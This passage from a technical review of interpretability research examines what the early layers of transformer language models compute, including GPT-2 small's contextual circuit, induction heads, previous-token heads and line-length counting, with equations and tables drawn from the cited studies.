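Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, tried to separate the two problems. They gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, "cygnet". A typo turns "young" into "youneg", which the tokenizer cuts into "you" and "neg". For comparison, they also cut the correct spelling into the same number of pieces, as "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron by

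$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

where each $s_n$ is the neuron's average activity on one version of the text. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the misspelling itself and not just to the extra pieces. Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5% typo neurons.

These neurons span much more of the model than the components that join split words. Gemma 2 models have many in the early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have many in the late layers. All three families have many in the middle layers, which Tsuji and colleagues suggest use the wider context to work out what the writer meant.

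"Typo neurons" probably help process words in general and become more active when the spelling is wrong, so their name is a little misleading. Switching them off in the smallest Gemma 2 model lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, but it also lowered accuracy on correctly spelled ones from 100% to 84%. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect on either.

Early activity doesn't always mean the model has repaired a typo. In the two larger Gemma 2 models, more of the typo neurons were in the early layers when the model answered incorrectly. In Gemma 2 models of every size, more of the typo neurons were between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers when the model answered correctly despite the typo.

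## How the first layer summarises the surrounding text

A head only needs to look back a few tokens to join word pieces. Half of the heads in GPT-2 small's layer 0 look back much further, with positional kernels that decay slowly over roughly the last 50 tokens. Gibson argues that these six heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) together produce a summary of the surrounding text, and that neurons in the same layer's MLP use it to detect properties such as topic or dialect. He calls this the contextual circuit. If he is right, layer 0 adds information about the passage that could not come from the current token or from joining the pieces of a word.

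### Why the softmax denominator varies little

These heads are hard to analyse mainly because of the softmax denominator, $D = \sum_l k_l\,c_l$, which divides each product of positional kernel $k_j$ and content factor $c_j$. Each product depends on only one earlier token, but $D$ depends on all of them, so changing one word alters the attention paid to every other word slightly. If $D$ were constant, we could work out each token's contribution separately.

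Because the kernel weights sum to one, $D$ is a weighted average of the content factors, and an average over many tokens varies less than one over a few. To see how much less, suppose that the earlier tokens are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that we hold the current token constant. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathrm{Var}(c)\sum_{j<n} k_j^2$$

with $n$ as the current position. If the kernel spreads evenly over $m$ tokens, each weight is $1/m$ and the squares sum to $1/m$. The standard deviation of $D$ is then 14% of the content factor's own standard deviation for a head spread over 50 tokens, and 45% for one spread over 5. The broader head's denominator is about 3.2 times steadier ($\sqrt{10}$).

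A decaying kernel can do better still, since it never cuts off completely. If its weights fall to 37% of their starting value over 50 tokens, their squares sum to about 0.01, the same as for equal weights over 100 tokens. This requires enough preceding text, because ten tokens into a document, a kernel can average over at most ten tokens.

Gibson uses standard inequalities to bound how often $D$ can stray far from its mean. Chebyshev's inequality, for example, gives

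$$P\big(|D - \bar{D}| \ge t\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)\sum_{j<n} k_j^2}{t^2}$$

Suppose the content factor's standard deviation is half its mean. For the head that spreads its attention over 50 tokens, the chance that $D$ is off by at least 20% of that mean is at most 12.5%. For the head that spreads its attention over 5, the formula gives an upper bound of 125%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

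Real tokens are not independent, so this argument is only a reason to expect stability. Because it also assumes a fixed distribution of tokens, it predicts that $D$ will stay near one value within a text, but not that this value will be the same for a novel and a computer program.

Measurements mostly support both kinds of stability. Gibson replaced the token at the current position with "the" and calculated $D$ for each of the six heads. In a few sample texts, $D$ was moderately stable from one position to the next. Across 1,000 texts from OpenWebText, the value of $D$ halfway through GPT-2's context window clustered around a central value for every head, though more tightly for some heads than for others.

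The denominators of heads 0, 6 and 8 vary the most. Each of these heads emphasises stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") differently from other words, so its denominator varies with the local density of stop words. Program code has an unusual density of them and produces outliers in heads 6 and 8. Code also affects head 2, where the denominator settled around a clearly different value for a Java program than for prose.

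### From six heads to a bag of tokens

If we replace each head's denominator with a constant $D_h$, its output becomes a weighted sum with one term per token. The six kernels are also similar enough for one median kernel to stand in for all of them, so the outputs can be added:

$$\sum_{h}\text{head}_h \approx \sum_j k_j\,u(t_j), \qquad u(t) = \sum_{h} \frac{c^h(t)\,v^h(t)\,W_O^h}{D_h}$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, and each vocabulary entry $t$ has a single vector $u(t)$ that combines what all six heads would copy from it. The sum is a weighted bag of recent tokens, with more weight on nearer ones. Order hardly matters because the weights fall slowly with distance. If they fall to 37% over 50 tokens, moving a word four positions further back lowers its weight by only 8%.

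For each token $t$ in the vocabulary, multiplying $u(t)$ by an MLP neuron's input weights gives how strongly that token pushes the neuron up or down. The six heads' total effect on the neuron is the average of these numbers over the recent text, weighted by the kernel. The calculation also needs the scale of the LayerNorm before the MLP, which Gibson treats as fixed for a given current token and position.

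The values of $D_h$ depend on what ordinary text looks like, so he can't get them from the weights alone. He takes them from one "calibration text" with an average share of stop words. He also fixes the current token as "the" and the position as the middle of the context window. After that, he can calculate every token's effect on every neuron in the layer without running the model again.

The result resembles a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method once common in spam filters. It gives each word a score for how much more often the word occurs in one kind of text than in another, then adds the scores, ignoring word order. The neuron's nonlinear function then produces strong activity only when the total is high enough.

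Averaging removes random differences between individual tokens and leaves what is typical of the passage. The typical content factor is similar in most prose, so the denominator $D$ stays nearly constant. But the typical values of $u(t)$ differ between an article about football and one about medicine, so averaging also makes the topic signal more reliable.

### Neurons found from the weights

To find neurons that respond to the summary, Gibson ranked the vocabulary by the absolute size of each token's effect on a neuron. He kept the neuron if the twentieth-largest effect exceeded 5. A token with an effect of 5 and a kernel weight of 0.02 adds only 0.1 to the neuron's input, so it takes a number of related tokens to make much difference.

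He set the threshold so that at least 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons would pass. A different threshold would have given a different count, so the count doesn't measure how many neurons in the layer depend on context.

The main example is neuron 704, which responds to Commonwealth English. The tokens that raise its activation most include "UK", "favour", "centre", "whilst" and "NHS", and those that lower it most include "favor", "center", "gotten", "Texas" and "baseball". The neuron was inactive throughout the calibration text, so British spelling in that text can't explain its discovery.

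Neuron 704 responds to both spelling and subject matter, so an article about London in American spelling would contain some tokens that raise its activation and others that lower it. The list also contains fragments such as "recogn" and "emphas", while "recognize" appears on the American side as a whole word. This is probably because GPT-2's vocabulary has a single entry for "recognize" but not for "recognise", so the tokenizer has to split the British form, and the split becomes evidence of British spelling.

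For most of the other neurons, Gibson gave the top 50 tokens to DeepSeek-R1, a language model, and asked it to name the topic. The table shows some of the results.

| Neuron | Label | Some of the tokens that push it up |
|---|---|---|
| 508 | Astronomy | "Jupiter", "telescope", "wavelength", "helium" |
| 1231 | Cryptocurrency | "Bitcoin", "wallet", "rypt", "thereum" |
| 2920 | Legal language | "pursuant", "thereof", "subsection", "hereby" |
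| 2585 | Marxist theory | "Marx", "capitalist", "thou", "sacred" |
| 1382 | Medical symptoms | "malaria", "headache", "famous", "Genius" |

Some of the labels are unconvincing. The list for neuron 2585 also includes "upon", "hast" and "Divine", so the neuron may respond to old-fashioned formal prose more than to Marxism. The published set is also cleaner than the full one, because DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to reject neurons whose lists were mostly odd fragments or seemed offensive. Gibson says several of the neurons he left out seem to encode social stereotypes.

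Related words also tend to have similar embeddings, so even a random direction might produce a list of tokens that looks like a topic. Comparing these neurons with random directions would show how much of the apparent meaning comes from the embeddings. Neuron 704 is harder to explain this way. "Favour" and "favor" push it in opposite directions, although their embeddings are probably close because the words mean the same thing and occur in similar sentences.

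Researchers already knew that models contain neurons that respond to context. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, for example, found them in several models by running text through each one and looking for neurons whose activity matched a known property. The contextual circuit explains how such a neuron gets its information, so researchers can predict from the weights what the neuron will respond to.

### How accurate the approximation is

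To test the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText, replacing the current token with "the" at each position and leaving the other tokens unchanged. He multiplied the actual output of the six heads by a neuron's input weights and compared the result with the predicted effect. For the selected neurons, the median correlation was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%.

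With a correlation of 0.95, rescaling and shifting the predictions would cut the unexplained share to about 10%. The few percentage points above that probably come from predictions that are consistently too high, too low or on the wrong scale. Gibson noticed a small systematic bias in some neurons, which he can't explain.

The errors are larger when a text has an unusual share of stop words. A separate set of comparisons paired a text that a neuron should respond to with a control text that it shouldn't. The predictions were good for neuron 508, where the astronomy text and the control both had typical stop-word densities. For neuron 1710, which activates on religious texts, the predictions consistently underestimated the heads' effect on the Bible text.

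A wrong denominator changes the size of a single head's contribution but not its direction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a head's content factor is 3 for stop words and 1 for everything else. If 40% of the calibration text is stop words, $D$ is 1.8. In a program where stop words make up 10%, the true value is 1.2, so the approximation gives only two-thirds of the head's real contribution. Across six heads with different errors, the balance between them could also change. Gibson suggests calibrating on a program when studying code, or grouping texts by their denominators and using separate constants for each group.

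The test covers only part of a neuron's input, which also includes the current token's embedding, the position vector and the output of the other six heads. Neuron 704 could therefore receive a strong Commonwealth signal and still stay inactive at certain tokens. The test also doesn't show how far the summary depends on the current token, because it used "the" at every position. Content factors depend on both the earlier token and the current one, so the same words could have quite different weights in the bag at "iens".

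The approximation also treats the six heads as if they all did one job, which may be too simple. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports an early-layer head with three unrelated behaviours in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. The head links the pieces of split words, links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. GPT-2's contextual heads could also have further behaviours that make little difference to an average over web text.

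### Context features in other studies

Sparse autoencoders give some independent evidence that heads summarise context. Kissane and colleagues found some features in GPT-2 small's early heads that track context over short or long distances. However, most of the features they found in layers 0 to 3 respond to single tokens or pairs of tokens, and features for more complex concepts become common only from layer 4. By that measure, most of what the early heads do is not summarising context, though the method can easily miss features spread across several heads.

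In a small two-layer model, researchers traced the source of a context feature that is active throughout texts about pets. Its information comes mainly from earlier words such as "dog", "canine" and "veterinary", which account for over 90% of its variance when it is strongly active. One attention head supplies most of this information by attending to such words and copying from them. The feature also directly raises the scores of pet-related words as next-token predictions, which is one obvious use for a topic summary.

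This feature depends on earlier words as a bag of tokens, which suggests that the general method isn't unique to GPT-2 small. However, it doesn't replicate the contextual circuit, because it is in layer 1, the model's last layer.

Another feature in the same two-layer model would be hard to compute from such a bag. It is active inside questions that begin with "Which" and stops when the question ends. The question is over by the end of "Which one? He left" but still open at the end of "He left. Which one", yet a slowly decaying bag would represent the two passages in much the same way, apart from the punctuation. Kissane and colleagues found that at least three heads contribute to this feature.

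### What this means for the cleanup account

Neuron 704 is evidence against the narrow cleanup account. The current token in the test was always "the", so if the six heads affect the neuron differently at the same position in two texts, the difference must come from earlier tokens. Layer 0's heads therefore give that layer's MLP information about the wider context, and in GPT-2 the MLP can pass this information on.

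The broad cleanup account, which adds the repair of split words, doesn't cover this either, because no way of splitting "the" into tokens could indicate that a passage is about astronomy.

The circuit begins to analyse the text before the model has joined word pieces into whole words. Layer 0's heads read the raw pieces, and neuron 1231 responds to "rypt" and "thereum", which look like fragments of "crypto" and "Ethereum". If GPT-2 small joins words as slowly as the larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, it starts to classify the passage well before it has finished joining the pieces.

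The summary contains the same information for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", apart from tiny differences in weight, so it can't represent who did what or which noun a "not" applies to. It also treats "social" and "security" as two separate pieces of evidence, even when they form a phrase. Later layers, or the heads with local kernels, would have to capture these relationships.

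The circuit also doesn't show that the topic signal matters to the model's predictions. The context-free part of layer 0's output could still be nearly enough for those predictions if later layers did not use neuron 704's output, or if they recomputed the dialect.

Gibson compares predicted and actual inputs to neurons, but he doesn't switch the neurons off or edit them, and there seems to be no published causal test of this circuit. Such a test would need to consider several neurons together. Neurons 300 and 704, for example, share the same list of top tokens, so both respond to British text. But the list doesn't describe their output weights, which determine what each neuron adds to the residual stream. The two could reinforce each other or partly cancel out, so removing only one could give a misleading result.

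### Would rotary models do the same?

No one seems to have replicated the contextual circuit in a rotary model either. Gibson limits his claims to models that add position information to the token vectors or directly to the attention scores.

A rotary model could build broad heads from the query and key entries that rotate slowly, because distance hardly affects them. This fits earlier work, cited in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026), which found that Gemma-7B used slow rotations to carry semantic information and fast ones to build heads that attend by position.

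Slow rotation may not be enough for a summary that reaches far back. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled experiments that standard rotary encoding acts more like a bounded preference for nearby tokens. It can impair tasks that require equal access to distant tokens, whatever their position. This matters less for a summary of the last 50 tokens than for one of a whole document, and GPT-2's contextual heads have roughly the same preference anyway.

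In Pythia, a search for neurons like 704 would have to start in layer 1, because the model's parallel blocks mean that layer 0's neurons don't receive the output of layer 0's heads. In a rotary model with sequential blocks, such as Llama 2, the search could start in layer 0, as in GPT-2.

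## Early signals that later attention heads rely on

The contextual circuit puts information about the surrounding text into layer 0's output, but nobody has shown that later layers use it. To support the structured account, researchers need to identify both an early signal and the later component that uses it. The best examples come from studies that started with something a model does well, such as repeating a phrase, and traced it back to the early layers.

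### The induction circuit

If a text contains "_sap" followed by "iens" and later contains "_sap" again, "iens" is a good guess for the next token. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs learn a general version of this rule, which is to predict B after a pattern A B … A. They call the heads that apply it induction heads.

At the second A, an induction head has to attend to B. But nothing about the token B by itself makes it relevant. It matters only because it came after A, so something must first record this at B's position. The two layers do this as follows:

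1. In layer 0, one head attends mainly to the previous token and copies information about it into the residual stream. The vector at B now contains B's own embedding and a record that the previous token was A.
2. In layer 1, the induction head at the second A computes its query from A's embedding. The keys reflect the records that layer 0 wrote, so the best match is at B.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the second A, which raises the score for B as the next token.

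If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, the part of the layer 1 score that matters is

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{(e_{t_i}W_Q)\cdot(u_{t_{j-1}}W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the layer 0 head writes after reading token $t$. The score is high when the token before position $j$ is the same as the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output changes another head's keys. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to the first position and adds very little.

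They tested the explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, so they weren't relying on word pairs memorised in training. The weights also fit the explanation. When the team multiplied out the path from layer 0's previous-token head into the keys of the induction heads, the resulting matrix strongly favoured matches between identical tokens. (They later found a bug that had affected their figure showing how strongly the heads connect, and published a corrected one.)

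In this circuit, layer 0's output improves predictions almost entirely through layer 1. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this in a small transformer that had learned an induction task with 99.99% accuracy. Removing the output of layer 0's heads from the final prediction, while keeping layer 1's attention patterns and value vectors unchanged, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, the same heads had contributed to predictions directly.

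*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough for induction. Layer 0 needs only position to copy each token's identity one place forward, and layer 1 needs only to compare tokens. The copying is simple, but it isn't a way of repairing words split by the tokenizer, because it is just as useful when every token is already a whole word.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

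Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later. In a model with one attention layer, the key at B depends only on B and its position. A head at the second A can therefore attend more to B if the two tokens often occur together in the training data, but its attention score for B can't depend on which token came before B in this text.

Elhage and colleagues describe such models as tables of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token and the current token together change the probability of the next one. For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" can raise the score for "mind". Because the scoring and copying parts of a head are separate, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote the mistaken "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

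Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a more general limit. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision gives the right answer for every text of length $n$, then

$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

The product of the three must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. This result holds even for a vocabulary of three symbols. It also holds for any position encoding and any function applied to each position after attention, so a larger MLP doesn't help.

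The proof uses sequences like this one:

$$0\;1\quad 0\;0\quad \text{?}\;1\quad \text{?}$$

The correct output at the last "?" is 1, because 1 followed the earlier "?". The second symbol in each pair is a possible answer, and the earlier "?" marks the correct one. Each head combines the answer symbols into a weighted average and a total weight. Neither changes when the marker moves to another pair, because an answer symbol's value and score don't depend on the symbol before it. But the model must be correct wherever the marker is, so the averages and total weights must preserve every answer. With $k$ pairs, the heads need enough capacity to hold $k$ independent bits.

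With two layers, the number of heads and the dimension can stay constant while the precision grows only with the logarithm of $n$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends this two-layer result to induction heads that match the last several tokens instead of one. An earlier construction for such heads used three layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that one-layer models have a similar limit when recognising correctly nested brackets.

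However, the theorem doesn't prove that GPT-2 small needs a second layer for induction. The model's context window holds 1,024 tokens, enough for 511 pairs and a final symbol. Even if we count only 64 numbers per head at 16 bits each, the twelve heads of layer 0 carry 12,288 bits, far more than 511. The practical case for two layers comes from experiments, cited by Sanford and colleagues, in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on an induction task that two-layer transformers learned.

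### Repeated names in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one in which John and Mary go to the shops and John gives away a bag. The sentence stops at "to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The model scored the correct name above the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. The logit difference, which is the correct name's score minus the other name's score, averaged 3.56.

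They found 26 attention heads that do most of the work. One route through them begins in layer 0:

- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John" and write a signal about its position.
- At the final "to", heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John" and copy this signal. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.
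- Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 use the signal in their queries. It steers them away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

To find out which heads feed which, the team developed path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names, but only along the path to a chosen set of later heads. Other heads that could have passed on the change kept their original outputs. If the logit difference fell, that connection mattered. The value vectors of the S-inhibition heads depended most on four earlier heads, the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9.

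To test what these heads write, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with their outputs on sentences that had a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the names but kept the positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. The heads therefore mostly pass on where the earlier copy is, not which name it was. Patching in outputs from sentences with a longer opening barely changed the logit difference (3.56 before patching and 3.57 after), so the signal probably represents the distance between the two copies.

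This fits the earlier point that head 0.1 could signal a repeat only through the position vectors of the copies. However, Wang and colleagues didn't check the head's weights to confirm that it copies position.

Layer 0 makes a large contribution to this circuit. The logit difference was 3.10 when all heads outside the circuit were replaced by their averages. Also removing heads 0.1 and 0.10 reduced it to 1.05, and then removing head 3.0 reduced it to 0.60. Head 0.10 is a less precise duplicate detector. It usually attends strongly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it also attends to the earlier copy. Head 0.10 is also one of the six contextual heads, so it probably has more than one function.

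Removing these heads might hurt the intact model less, because it has backup heads that the reduced circuit may lack. When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that copy "Mary", for example, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The circuit is also incomplete, since removing some deliberately chosen sets of heads affected it and the full model very differently.

If the model depends on detecting repeats, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences and 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead.

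Replacing the first MLP's output with an average reversed the model's preference, while doing the same to any other single MLP had little effect. This fits the idea that the first MLP acts as an extended embedding. The first layer therefore provides both enriched tokens and a signal that depends on two positions.

### How GPT-2 small finds the previous token

GPT-2 small has an induction circuit too, but its main previous-token heads are in layers 2 and 4 rather than layer 0. Wang and colleagues used path patching to show that these heads, 2.2 and 4.11, supply the keys that the induction heads match. Head 4.11 is especially precise and gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined.

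GPT-2 small seems able to find the previous token without the simplest method, which would be to look for the position vector one place back. A researcher replaced the model's position vectors with averages over groups of up to ten neighbouring positions, so that each group shared one vector. The model still completed a repeated phrase correctly with more than 99% confidence, and head 4.11's attention pattern hardly changed. Performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100. In layer 0, the change affected heads 4 and 7 most, as we would expect if they join neighbouring word pieces.

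The model must therefore have another source of information about order. Tokens can attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, so an early head that averages over everything so far takes in one more token at each position. If it gives them equal weight, the average position vector changes from one position to the next by

$$\bar{p}_{i+1} - \bar{p}_i = \frac{p_{i+1} - \bar{p}_i}{i+1}$$

Even if positions 41 and 42 share one position vector, the averages of the position vectors up to each of them differ. This difference between neighbouring averages shrinks later in the text, unless the head has a decaying kernel. If such a head's weights fall to 37% over 50 tokens, each step moves the average about 2% of the way towards the newest position vector, even late in the text.

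To isolate the position signal, the researcher ran GPT-2 on one token repeated 1,024 times, so that only position could make the vectors differ. GPT-2's original position vectors form a helix. The vectors at layer 2 also formed a helix, in nearly the same three dimensions but with a different shape.

Head 2.2 and several other heads in layers 1 to 3 use this signal indirectly. Their attention scores rise towards later positions, which would normally favour the current token. But these heads also lower the scores of the current token and any token identical to it, so the previous token usually scores highest. The method fails when the previous token is identical to the current one, because both scores are then lowered.

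Head 4.11 works differently. Its score is highest at the previous position itself, so it probably reads information that the earlier, less precise heads have already worked out. Two further experiments support this:

- The researcher averaged the position signal inside the model over groups of ten. This badly damaged head 2.2 when done just before layer 2, but hardly affected head 4.11 when done just before layer 4.
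- At every fifth position, the researcher blocked attention to the previous token in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted head 4.11's attention even though the position vectors were intact.

The experiment blocked attention in four layers at once, so it doesn't show how much of the signal starts in layer 0. It also disabled the rough previous-token heads in layers 1 to 3, which might explain the whole effect. Layer 0 has several broad heads that could do the averaging. Blocking attention in that layer alone would be a better test.

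Later layers use head 4.11's output. When the researcher redirected the head's attention and doubled its output, the model's completion of a repeated phrase changed from "turtle" (99%) to "pirate" (65%). Redirecting the attention without doubling the output hardly changed the prediction, so other heads probably supply the same information.

This sequence of steps might also explain why larger GPT-2 models take so many layers to join word pieces. Busigin and Pinter suggested that models with learned position vectors must first compute which tokens are adjacent. In GPT-2 small, precise information about adjacency becomes available only in layer 4.

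### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line will break, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, which its input doesn't include. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, computes this number.

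The token embeddings carry information about each token's length, and layer 0's heads use it to start counting the characters in the line. The summed output of five of these heads predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Using eleven heads from layers 0 and 1 raises the $R^2$ to 0.97.

Each head makes a rough estimate. For the first $s$ tokens of a line, it attends to the preceding line break. After that, it spreads its attention over up to $r$ recent tokens. Since a token has about four characters on average, the estimates are roughly

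$$\begin{aligned} 4s &\quad \text{while the head attends to the line break} \\ 4(s+r) &\quad \text{once the line break is out of reach} \end{aligned}$$

The head then adjusts its estimate according to whether the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Head 0.1, for example, attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, and then to the previous four to eight tokens. Its basic estimate is therefore about 16 characters near the start of a line and 32 to 48 further along.

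One such head can distinguish only a few counts, but the five heads switch at different distances, so their sum is much more precise. Layer 1's heads repeat the procedure and also take layer 0's estimate as input and refine it.

Gurnee and colleagues also identified the components that use the count. They used an attribution graph, which maps how features inside the model activate or suppress each other, to trace the prediction of a line break. Later "boundary heads" compare the current count with the width of earlier lines and attend to a previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

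To test whether the model depends on the count, the team removed the directions that represent it from one early layer. This had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count within six dimensions of the residual stream at three neighbouring early layers, and this changed whether the model broke the line. These results show that the model uses the count that layer 0 begins, but they don't isolate layer 0, because the edits affect everything the early layers have contributed up to that point.

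Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "perception" describes the early layers better than "detokenization". The broad cleanup account doesn't fit this example, at least, because a vocabulary entry could record that a token has six letters, but no tokenizer could store how far along the line that token will appear.

### Chosen tasks and later layers

All of these results come from tasks that researchers selected. Such tasks can show that a model uses an early signal, but not how much of what the early layers compute is similar. Wang and colleagues, for example, built their sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Kissane and colleagues' autoencoder results on repeated names suggested that such signals may matter little in most text and a great deal in some of it.

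This objection applies less to induction and line breaking. Induction heads work on random tokens and occur in many models. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier research that grouped a small Pythia model's predictions by the skills they seemed to require. Line breaking was one of the 400 main groups.

A second objection is that larger models often find the previous token after layer 0. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) looked for heads that specialise in this in Pythia 1B and two open OLMo models. The table lists the top heads it reports and the two that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

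| Model | Leading previous-token heads, strongest first | Number in layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.11, 2.2 | 0 of 2 |
| Pythia 1B | 3.5, 6.3, 3.6, 1.3 | 0 of 4 |
| OLMo 1B | 11.10, 0.5, 1.2, 0.6 | 2 of 4 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8.10, 0.1, 6.6, 8.13 | 1 of 4 |

The strongest previous-token head is never in layer 0, although *Spectral Probe-Circuits* finds most of the previous-token specialists in layers 0 to 3. The induction heads that read their output tend to come later. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) studied twelve models and generally found induction heads in the early to middle layers. In a model that compresses keys and values into a shared vector, *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found previous-token heads across several early layers but all five induction heads in a single later layer.

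Some previous-token heads come near the end of a model. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave Llama 2-7B addition problems in which every example answer was one too high, and the model had to continue the pattern. The previous-token heads involved were in layers 27 to 30 of 32. They attend from an example's answer back to the "=" before it, probably to retrieve the result the model predicted there. If so, these heads must come late because the model has to compute the sum first. Llama 2-7B can still have other previous-token heads much earlier, such as those in layer 1 that Busigin and Pinter found joining word pieces.

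For induction, the objection is mostly right about layer 0 but not about the early layers as a group. The signals for repeated names and line length do begin in layer 0, although each result comes from a single model.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) tested how other models handle repeated names by removing attention heads one at a time while the models completed sentences like the one about Mary and John. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the heads that mattered most were in layer 0. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they were in layer 23, and in Pythia models they were scattered over many layers. The results for the two larger Qwen models could mean that layer 0 detects the repeated name. But removing a head also removes the context-free part of its output, and losing that could damage the prediction for reasons unrelated to repetition. Path patching would help distinguish these explanations.

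### Later heads that erase early output

Some of what the early layers write may be temporary. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than a single MLP has neurons, so its space is limited. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that some components do "memory management" by reading a signal and writing its negative, so that other components can reuse the space. They had seen hints of this in the weights, such as neurons whose output nearly reversed their input.

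*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found a clearer case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer. Later heads consistently remove much of what head 0.2 adds to the residual stream.

Erasure can distort the results of direct logit attribution, a common method that multiplies a component's output by the model's output matrix to see which next tokens it promotes. Suppose head 0.2 adds a vector $u$ and later heads add $-0.9u$. The method would attribute a large effect on the prediction to head 0.2 and a large opposite effect to the later heads, although only $0.1u$ reaches the output. It would also omit any effect $u$ had through other components that used it before the later heads erased most of it.

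A temporary signal is compatible with the structured account, because later layers may need an intermediate result only briefly. In the induction circuit, for example, the record of the previous token is no longer needed once the induction head has matched it. But erasure alone doesn't show that anything used the signal, since the model might be removing output that has become unhelpful. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by removing head 0.2's output from the input of each later component in turn, except the heads that erase it, and checking whether the predictions get worse.

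## Replacing early-layer work with lookup tables

If early layers mostly retrieve fixed information about a token or a short phrase, a lookup table should be able to supply it instead. We can work out from a model's design what a table for single tokens could hold. For phrases, researchers have trained new models with a table built in, and it is harder to judge what we can learn from these models about ordinary ones.

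### What a table can hold for each token

In a rotary model, layer 0's input is the token embedding alone, so everything the layer computes before the tokens interact has one fixed value per vocabulary entry. Graef (2024), in *Transformer tricks*, proposes computing these values once, storing them in place of the embeddings and deleting the weights that produced them. How much of layer 0 fits into such a table depends on the model:

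| Part of layer 0 | Pythia (rotary, parallel) | Mistral-7B (rotary, sequential) | GPT-2 (learned positions, sequential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | Yes | Yes | No |
| MLP output | Yes | No | No |
| Attention weights and the heads' output | No | No | No |

In Pythia-6.9B, each row of the table holds a query, a key, a value and the extended embedding, so it grows from 4,096 numbers to 16,384. The model still has to rotate the queries and keys, compute the attention weights, average the values and map the result back into the residual stream, because these steps depend on position or on other tokens.

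Mistral-7B's first MLP reads what the heads have added, so a table can't hold its output. GPT-2 adds a position vector before the layer starts, so a full table would need a row for every combination of token and position, or about 51 million rows. (For queries, keys and values, one could store the token's and the position's contributions separately and combine them later, but this wouldn't help with the MLP.)

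By Graef's counts, the table replaces 92% of the weights in layer 0 of Pythia-6.9B and 12% of those in layer 0 of Mistral-7B. Savings for a whole 32-layer model are at most about 3%, and the stored model grows by 6% for Pythia and 2% for Mistral.

The 92% figure doesn't measure how much the heads matter, so it isn't strong support for the narrow cleanup account. The substitution is exact and leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and this would be true even if later layers depended entirely on layer 0's attention.

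The method is older than transformers. *Sharp Models on Dull Hardware* (2017) used it in translation systems and found that storing only the 8,000 most frequent words cut the table's memory by 90% while covering more than 95% of tokens. The method worked only for the first hidden layer, because the input to every later layer depends on context.

*MemoryLLM* (2026) gets around this limit by training transformers in which the MLP at every layer depends only on the current token, so a table can hold all of the MLPs' outputs. Removing one MLP at a time from these models did the most damage in the first few layers. In an ordinary model, removing an early or late MLP did more damage than removing one in between. Context-free information thus seems to be most useful early on, as we would expect under the narrow cleanup account. But these MLPs can't use context by design, so the result doesn't show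 that early MLPs in ordinary models ignore it.

### A table for short phrases

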